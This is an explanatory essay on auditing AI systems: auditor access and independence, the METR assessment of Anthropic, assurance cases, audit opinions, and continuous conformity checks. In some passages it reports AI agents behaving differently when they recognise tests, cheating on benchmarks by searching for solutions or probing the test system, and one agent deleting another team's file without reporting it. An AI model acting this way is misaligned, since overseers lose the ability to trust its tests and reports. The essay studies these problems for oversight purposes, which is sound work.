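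A November report shows how much can remain hidden from readers even when assessors have extensive access. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

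Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators state that they could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

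METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is a valuable safeguard because readers at least know where the gaps are. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

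### Reasons for secrecy

Developers have good reasons to limit access. Anthropic argues that some information could help malicious actors, and that details of its computing and training are commercially sensitive. Privacy is another reason, since the lender's files contain incomes and debts, and any copy an auditor makes could also be stolen. Attackers also target auditors. METR says attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its publicly accessible systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

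Some arrangements protect information without keeping it from the auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests letting part of the audit team see the most sensitive material on the company's premises, under a strict nondisclosure agreement. The public can get a redacted report, while the board, executives and in some cases regulators get the full one. The lender could let its auditor run a program on the customer database and take away only the counts.

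The paper also suggests that an AI program could summarise material too sensitive to share. But if the company chose the program and wrote its instructions, the auditor would again be relying on the company's account. It would be safer for the auditor to write the instructions and compare a random sample of the summaries with the originals on site.

These arrangements help the auditor but not the public. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their underlying evidence as possible. Cotra says companies could then learn from each other's safety methods, readers could judge whether the evaluator had done a good job, and outside scientists, who gain less than company staff from fast development, could help set standards.

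She adds that it is too early to talk mainly about auditing and verifying, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to confirm or disprove. The lender's claim that "the model is robust" has the same problem, but the lender can quickly make it precise. There are no settled methods yet for measuring whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control.

Brundage and his co-authors are more willing to rely on published conclusions, since many details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. This seems reasonable for the lender's income test, because another auditor could repeat it and expect the same result. Cotra's argument is stronger for frontier models, because experts can read the same evidence differently and a reader who sees only the conclusion cannot tell a sound judgement from a lenient one. She accepts that full transparency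 isn't possible, and notes that METR did not publish its prompts or code for one of its investigations.

### Who pays, and who chooses the tests

An auditor with full access may still have a reason to be lenient. If the lender pays its auditor €80,000 a year and can hire another firm next year, the auditor knows it could lose the contract over a harsh report. The lender might also ask several firms how they would judge the system before choosing one. If each of three firms has an independent 30% chance of passing a weak system, the chance that at least one would pass it is 66%.

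*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors disclose their financial relationships, work under standard terms that prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and observe waiting periods when staff move between auditors and developers. It also calls for other ways of paying auditors. For example, a regulator could collect a fee from every lender and assign the auditors itself.

By Anthropic's own standard, evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR took no payment for its November assessment, although Anthropic let it use its models for free, which METR did mostly for data analysis. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it does not need Anthropic's money. It still needs Anthropic's permission to do this kind of work.

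In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison. He argues that METR has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, and is too close to the company. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest.

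The objection about authority is the hardest to answer. A bank cannot dismiss its supervisors because it dislikes their findings, but Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily and can end the arrangement. The social ties between METR and Anthropic are also a real weakness. Despite these ties, METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's reports, but those reviews cannot show whether it would have been harsher towards a company it had no ties to.

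Who chooses an audit's questions can matter as much as who pays for it. For the August risk report, Anthropic wrote the claims and selected the evidence before METR reviewed them. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors define the measures and criteria themselves. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, applied one exercise to all four companies, which gives each company less room to choose the questions that suit it.

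Most of the 58 documents in Davis and colleagues' review of research on auditing whole AI systems also lack an independent, external auditor. This is only weak evidence about what companies do, because nearly two-thirds of the documents propose or outline an audit method rather than apply an existing one, only three concern finance, and the researchers ran their database searches in November 2024. They also found that access to information and resources strongly influenced how people designed the audits. An auditor with limited access may test what they can reach and leave out the part most likely to fail.

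### When a model recognises a test

Even an independent auditor with full access can get misleading results if the system behaves differently during tests. A language model may detect signs that a case is artificial, such as an unusually tidy file or an applicant called Test User, and then act more carefully than it would with a real applicant. Evaluators call this ability evaluation awareness. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion but raised the concern that evaluation awareness weakened the results of its alignment tests.

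The lender's scoring model doesn't have this problem, because it receives only the entries and returns the same estimate whoever sent them. The concern is greater for an AI agent that reads complaints and decides what to do.

Running more tests does not solve the problem of an agent that recognises when it is being tested. Suppose the agent mishandles 2% of real complaints, but recognises four out of five tests and handles those correctly. It then fails only 0.4% of all tests. A set of 299 tests has a 30% chance of showing no failures, compared with 0.2% if the agent recognised none of them. The auditor could therefore get a clean result and conclude that the failure rate was below 1% when it was actually 2%. If the agent recognised every test, no number of tests would reveal a failure.

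The auditor can make tests harder to recognise by replaying real past complaints in a copy of the working system. They can also check the agent's written reasoning for remarks about being in a test, but the absence of such remarks proves little, because models often leave out things that influenced their answers. With white-box access, an auditor might look inside the model for signs that it recognises the test, but the lender cannot give that access to a model it rents.

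A more practical check is to have a person review a random sample of complaints the agent has already handled. If the agent fails much more often on these than on comparable tests, the auditor should not use the test results to estimate its failure rate. The lender can do this without seeing inside the model, and the agent can't treat the sampled complaints differently because they are chosen after it has handled them.

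## How evidence becomes a verdict, and how long the verdict holds

The lender's auditor now has letter samples, log checks, test results and a count of the errors that reviewers caught. Some of this evidence supports the lender's claims and some contradicts them. The auditor has to draw a conclusion from the evidence and say how long people should rely on that conclusion.

### Checklists and assurance cases

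One method is to list every objective and require the system to meet all of them, as CMMC does. A checklist is quick to apply and leaves an assessor little room to excuse one failure because everything else went well. Two assessors who read the same refusal letter will usually agree on whether it mentions the right to a human review.

But a checklist can't catch a fault that its writers didn't think of, and its items may cover only whether a test took place, not how it went. A longer list also makes it more likely that a compliant organisation fails by mistake. If an assessor wrongly fails 1% of the items that an organisation meets, and these mistakes are independent, a fully compliant organisation has a 67% chance of failing at least one of 110 items. A scheme can avoid this by allowing a few exceptions.

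The other method is an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim to its evidence and states what would defeat the claim. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim is about safety. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) traces the method to safety-critical engineering, where engineers treat safety as a claim that needs structured evidence rather than something to measure directly.

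For the lender, the main claim might be that refused applicants receive the real reasons. This depends on two smaller claims, that the list of reasons matches the scoring model and that the letter matches the list. The deletion tests support the first and the sample of letters supports the second. Whoever writes the case then lists the possible defeaters. For example, the person comparing letters with lists might not recognise a wrong reason. The auditor can answer this by adding ten deliberately wrong letters to the sample and counting how many the person finds. A defeater that nobody answers stays in the case as an open doubt.

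Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is a published example of this kind of argument. Unlike a checklist, it stated how strong each of its four arguments about severe misalignment was and named a possible defeater, which is that the models may recognise when they are being tested.

The main weakness of an assurance case is that its author usually wants it to succeed. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, so the work became a paperwork exercise. An assurance case also takes longer to read than a checklist, and competent readers can weigh the same argument differently.

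The auditor can use both a checklist and an argument. A checklist is enough for questions that inspection can settle, such as whether each letter contains the required notices. A claim that the letters resist attack needs an argument, preferably with someone outside the lender looking for defeaters.

### Why overlapping evidence counts for less

Suppose 95% of compliant systems pass a certain test, but so do 40% of non-compliant ones. Before the test, the auditor thinks the lender's system is as likely to be compliant as not. Out of 100 compliant and 100 non-compliant systems, 135 would pass, and 95 of those would be compliant. If the lender's system passes, it therefore has about a 70% chance of being compliant.

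Each pass multiplies the odds by 95/40, or 2.375. If the auditor runs three independent tests of this quality and the system passes them all, the odds rise to 13.4 to 1:

| Independent tests passed | Odds that the system is compliant | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2.4 to 1 | 70% |
| 2 | 5.6 to 1 | 85% |
| 3 | 13.4 to 1 | 93% |

Tests are independent here if, within the compliant and non-compliant groups separately, systems that pass one test are no more likely than the others to pass the next. Repeats of nearly the same test are not independent. Suppose that, among systems that passed the first run, 99% of the compliant ones and 97% of the non-compliant ones pass each repeat. Each repeat then multiplies the odds of compliance by only 1.02, and the chance of compliance after three passes is 71%.

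A failure counts for much more than a pass in this example. Only 5% of compliant systems fail the test, compared with 60% of non-compliant ones, so one failure divides the odds of compliance by 12. If the lender's system passes three independent tests and fails a fourth, the chance that it is compliant falls from 93% to 53%. An auditee that leaves out a single bad result can therefore change the conclusion.

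The lender's engineers may have run several robustness tests, all on the same 10,000 applications. If their extraction script left out everyone with two jobs, every test would miss a fault that affects those applicants. The auditor should count the tests as largely one piece of evidence about such faults, and look for evidence that doesn't depend on the script.

Auditors rarely know how often non-compliant systems pass a test, but they can sometimes estimate it by running the test on systems with known faults. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a similar check on an automated monitor that detects when AI models cheat in evaluations. Staff checked the monitor against examples of cheating that people had identified, to estimate how many it missed. The institute still presents its results as lower bounds. The lender's auditor could plant faults in copies of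 the scoring model and count how many pass.

### Materiality and the four opinions

An error is material if it could change a decision a reader bases on the report. Both its size and its nature matter. The lender's log has no entry for 15 of about 40,000 decisions. This small gap would matter little if the lender had approved all 15 applicants. But if all 15 were refused and never received a letter, the gap would be material because it would hide people who lost their chance to complain.

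Auditors of company accounts express their conclusion as one of four opinions. The PCAOB's *AS 3101* allows an unqualified opinion if the accounts as a whole are fair "in all material respects". The PCAOB's *AS 3105* covers the other three. University lecture notes titled *Auditors’ Reports* distinguish them by whether a problem is material and whether it is also pervasive, which broadly means that a reader can't set it aside and rely on the rest. An AI audit doesn't have to use these opinions, but they adapt well:

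| Opinion | When an auditor gives it | What it would mean for a claim about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | No material problem | The evidence supports the claim |
| Qualified | A material problem that is not pervasive | The evidence supports the claim, except for a named part |
| Adverse | A material and pervasive departure from the criteria | The claim is wrong |
| Disclaimer | The auditor could not get evidence, and the gap is material and pervasive | The auditor gives no opinion |

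Unlike an adverse opinion, a disclaimer (or an inconclusive verdict in a product evaluation) does not mean that the auditor found the claim to be false. An auditee with something to hide may prefer a disclaimer, so the auditor should state what evidence was missing and who withheld it.

An auditor can issue an unqualified opinion with too little evidence behind it. According to the PCAOB's *Proposed Rules on a Firm's System of Quality Control*, auditors had failed to obtain enough appropriate evidence for their opinions in about 40% of the company audits that PCAOB inspectors reviewed in 2022, up from 34% in 2021 and 29% in 2020. The accounts were not necessarily wrong, and the inspected audits may not be typical of all audits. Still, the firms were regulated and used rules far more settled than any for AI.

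### A verdict for the lender

Suppose the auditor has examined the lender's system for January to June 2026 and gives an opinion on each property.

The auditor's opinion on explainability is qualified. Deletion tests on all 4,000 refusals supported the lists of reasons, a random sample of 299 letters contained no wrong reason, and people who resembled the lender's applicants could use the letters. But in 37 letters the lender promised an approval that the software would not have given, because the stated change would only have moved the applicant into the band for human review. These are under 1% of letters, but the error is material because an applicant might sell a car to reduce a debt after reading such a promise. The auditor could remove the qualification if the lender rewrote the sentence and a check of every later letter found no false promises. A pattern of wrong reasons among a group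 such as applicants with short credit histories would make the opinion worse.

The opinion on traceability is also qualified. The 15 missing entries all came from an hour in March when the lender was moving its log to new storage. The auditor used web server and email provider records to establish what happened to each applicant. A larger problem is that the supplier says it replaced the language model on 9 March, but the log shows the old version until the end of the month. Nobody can be sure which model wrote some 500 letters. If the supplier's request records confirmed the date, the lender could add dated corrections to the log and the auditor could drop the exception. If reruns of logged decisions had produced different results, the opinion would have been adverse.

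Robustness needs two opinions because the auditor is testing two separate claims. The auditor gives an unqualified opinion on the claim that at least 99% of decisions stay the same when declared income changes by 2%, having repeated the engineers' test with added values between the two extremes and got much the same result. The report should disclose that 5% of decisions for self-employed applicants changed. If more than 1% of all decisions changed in a rerun on recent applications, the auditor would reverse this opinion. The auditor gives a disclaimer on the claim that the letters can't be made to reveal another customer's data, because the supplier refused permission for attacks on its model. Ten days of attacks by two experienced testers would be enough to form a view, and one confirmed leak would make the opinion adverse.

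The lender claims that its reviewers correct the software's mistakes. The auditor's opinion on this claim is adverse because the reviewers caught only 9 of 60 planted errors, and the problem is pervasive because it affects all 2,000 applications they handled. The head of risk has the power to stop the scoring model, and she stopped a copy of it without help, but that doesn't show that the reviewers correct mistakes. If the lender redesigned the review screen and the reviewers then caught 54 of 60 new errors of similar difficulty, the auditor could support the claim for the period after the change.

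Separate opinions give the lender's board more to act on than an all-or-nothing checklist, which would correctly record only a fail. The lender can keep using the scoring model but should correct one sentence in its letters. It should not pass text from the free-text box to the language model until someone has tested it, and it should stop telling applicants in the narrow band that a person has properly checked their case.

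### What makes a finding lapse

In the engineers' test, version 4.2 kept 99.3% of its decisions the same. That result will always be true of the test, but a later change to the system or its surroundings can make it a poor guide to the system's current decisions.

| Change | Findings that need new evidence | Findings that usually survive |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the scoring model | Income test, lists of reasons, stated changes | Completeness of the decision log |
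| New prompt for the language model | Letter sample, comprehension test, attack tests | Findings about the scoring model |
| New supplier | The same as for a new prompt, plus the contract, access to records and division of responsibility | Findings about the scoring model |
| Different applicants | Accuracy, and any average across applicants | Who can change the cut-off |
| New kind of attack | Conclusions from failed attacks | Results on typing errors |

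If refusals arrived evenly, about 111 of the auditor's 299 letters date from before the supplier replaced the language model on 9 March, and 188 from after it. The whole sample supports a claim about letters sent in the first half of the year. For the current model alone, a sample of 188 with no errors gives an upper limit of 1.6% wrong letters, which is too high to support a claim that at least 99% are correct. To support that claim, the auditor would have to draw another 111 letters at random from those sent since the change and find no errors.

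*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that every finding state the assumptions behind it and lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. One assumption behind the lender's income result is the mix of applicants. In the test, decisions changed for 5% of self-employed applicants, who made up 6% of all applicants, and for about 0.4% of the others. If the self-employed share rose above about 12.6%, more than 1% of all decisions would change and the claim would be false. The finding could therefore read "valid for version 4.2 with the cut-off of 1 March, while fewer than 12% of applicants are self-employed, and until 30 June 2027 at the latest".

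An experiment by the security firm Dreadnode suggests that tests need repeating even when someone has only edited a prompt. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) describes how the firm gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three different prompts and examined all 1,518 runs for cheating, such as searching the internet for a published solution. Under the strictest prompt, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more when told not to, and some cheating shifted from web searches to probing the test system itself. An auditor couldn't have predicted the effect on a particular model from the wording of the prompt.

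The effect of a prompt can also change with the model version. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a forum post that its author calls very tentative, reports the effect of adding one sentence telling Anthropic's models that they were in a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that sentence, Fable 5.2's cheating rate in that environment fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

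### How much models differ

It is risky for the lender to assume that a finding about its complaints agent still holds after a switch to another model from the same developer, as figures published in December 2026 by the security company Gray Swan show. The company's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) mentions an agent that had to free up space in a shared store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

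| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The figures for the Claude models and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tracker. The figure for Gemini 3.8 Flash comes from Faisal.

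If the lender moved its agent from Gemini 4 Neon to Gemini 4 Hydrogen, the supplier and probably the contract would stay the same, but the cheating rate on this test would more than double. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as Neon. A finding that is valid "while the supplier remains Google" would still be valid after a switch to either model, so it should name the exact model.

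The rates also depend on the benchmark. Gray Swan's figures for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 are identical, but on a different, unfinished benchmark, peralice measured averages of about 10% and 30%. Neither result measures how often an agent would mishandle the lender's complaints. The tables are useful for choosing a model and deciding when to test again.

### When the law requires a new assessment

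Article 43 of the AI Act will require the lender to repeat its conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters the system's intended purpose.

This legal test leaves out several of the changes in the table above. Suppose the lender puts its redesigned system into service in 2028 and retrains the scoring model every quarter, within limits it described in the first assessment. The retrained model would probably not count as a substantial modification, but the income result for the old version would still be weak evidence about the new one. A recession or a newly published attack doesn't modify the system, so the Act covers such events through the provider's duty to monitor the system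 after release rather than through a new conformity assessment. An auditor shouldn't treat the absence of a substantial modification as evidence that old findings still apply.

Periodic surveillance has the opposite weakness, because it follows the calendar whether or not anything has changed. An auditor who visits every June would discover the language model's 9 March replacement about three months late, and one who visits every February would discover it after eleven months. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors examine slow-moving matters such as governance periodically and in depth, and review major releases and serious incidents as they happen. It proposes using software to monitor whatever changes quickly.

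### Continuous assessment under CABCA

ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026) turns much of this into a procedure called CABCA. When ETSI, one of Europe's three official standards organisations, announced the specification in January, it argued that audits at a single point in time are "no longer sufficient" for AI systems that keep changing (ETSI, 2026).

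The provider first collects the requirements that apply to its system and translates them into risks, metrics and thresholds, written in a machine-readable format such as OSCAL. A program then gathers evidence from logs, model files and data samples on a schedule, whenever the provider deploys a new model, or after a warning sign such as a drop in performance. It compares the results with the thresholds to determine whether the system's conformity status is issued, adjusted or revoked. The provider can record the status itself or give an outside auditor access to the evidence. A certification body could also maintain a "living certificate" that its own software renews or withdraws.

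One of ETSI's examples is a model that forecasts sales for an online shop. It uses the population stability index (PSI), which measures how far current data has moved from the training data. For each category, the program multiplies the change in its share by the logarithm of the ratio between the new and old shares, and then adds up the results:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

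The hypothetical provider allows a PSI of up to 0.20. The PSI stays above that limit for three days and reaches 0.27, so the status becomes "non-conformant (temporary)". The provider then has eight days to retrain the model on recent data.

This would have caught a large shift that an annual audit might miss for months. But an alarm can miss a shift that matters if it tracks the wrong metric. Suppose the lender used the same threshold for the share of self-employed applicants. If that share rose from 6% to 13%, the PSI would be only 0.06, which counts as stable by the usual rule of thumb. The lender's claim about small income changes would already be false, because such changes would now alter more than 1% of decisions, but the alarm would not sound until the share passed about 20%. The lender would do better to rerun the income test itself every month on recent applications.

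The provider also chooses the thresholds. In ETSI's other example, a support assistant must not reveal personal data in its summaries or logs, and the provider accepts a rate of up to 0.5%. The software measures 0.3% and reports that the system conforms. At 0.3%, 12 of the lender's 4,000 letters could contain somebody else's data. ETSI requires the provider to justify each threshold and have stakeholders approve the method. If an outside auditor is involved, the auditor must verify or accept it. That approval deserves most of the auditor's attention, because the software then applies the threshold without checking whether it is justified.

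CABCA partly addresses the problem of rented models. A supplier can publish the status of its component through an interface that the lender's software queries automatically. This would have warned the lender on 9 March, if the supplier had reported the change honestly. ETSI acknowledges that the specification is not mandatory under the AI Act. Some audit work is also unsuited to automation. Software can count how often reviewers override a suggestion, but a person still has to plant realistic errors and find out why the reviewers missed them.

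### Whether standards neglect expiry and calibration

Srivastava and Sah argue that organisations often lack enough evidence for confident decisions about their AI systems, and that current standards don't help them recognise this. They describe six properties that evidence needs, and say that the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 give little explicit attention to two of them. One is temporal validity, meaning that the evidence still applies today. The other is calibration, meaning that stated confidence matches how often people are right.

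Their decision rule is to act only if confidence in a decision D, given the evidence E, exceeds a threshold τ that the organisation sets in advance:

Conf(D | E) > τ(D)

Srivastava and Sah give the example of two hospitals that use the same diagnostic model and both report 94% accuracy. One introduced it through a randomised trial, logs each disagreement between the model and a doctor, and monitors for changes. The other has only the accuracy figure. They conclude that only the first hospital can justify keeping the model in use, which seems right.

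Their complaint about expiry is only partly fair. Certification bodies already return each year, the AI Act requires monitoring after release, and ETSI has a full procedure for handling change. But these rules mostly set when somebody must look again. They don't require auditors to state the conditions under which each finding stops being valid, which a reader of an old report needs to know.

The paper's own model of expiry needs work. In one formula, confidence falls over time towards the level that would be reasonable with no evidence. In another, which Srivastava and Sah offer only as an illustration, it decays exponentially:

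Conf₀ × e^(−λ(t − t₀))

This falls towards zero, so if the auditor would give the system a 30% chance with no evidence, very old favourable evidence would eventually push confidence below 30%, as if it counted against the system. They also accept that evidence often loses value in jumps. The lender's evidence about its letters lost most of its value on the day in March when the supplier replaced the model. Named conditions therefore suit this case better than a decay rate.

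The argument about calibration is stronger. Accountants use "reasonable assurance" without attaching a number to it, so nobody can check whether they are right as often as they imply. The PCAOB's inspections show how often auditors collected too little evidence, but they don't measure how often the auditors' opinions were wrong. Nobody could tell from the lender's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate whether its auditor tends to be overconfident.

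Srivastava and Sah have not tested their framework on real decisions. They leave open how to combine evidence about risk, fairness and reliability into an overall judgement, and they don't deal with organisations that manipulate their evidence. They also attach confidence to decisions rather than to claims, which makes calibration harder to check. An auditor can find out whether fewer than 1% of letters were wrong, but can't easily observe whether a decision to keep using a model was "warranted".

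An auditor could record a confidence level for each finding and later retest a random selection. Suppose the auditor retests 40 findings recorded at 95% confidence and confirms only 26. If the retests used the original model versions, prompts and applicants, the auditor was right 65% of the time. Otherwise, some of the 14 failures may be findings that were correct at the time of the audit but no longer are.
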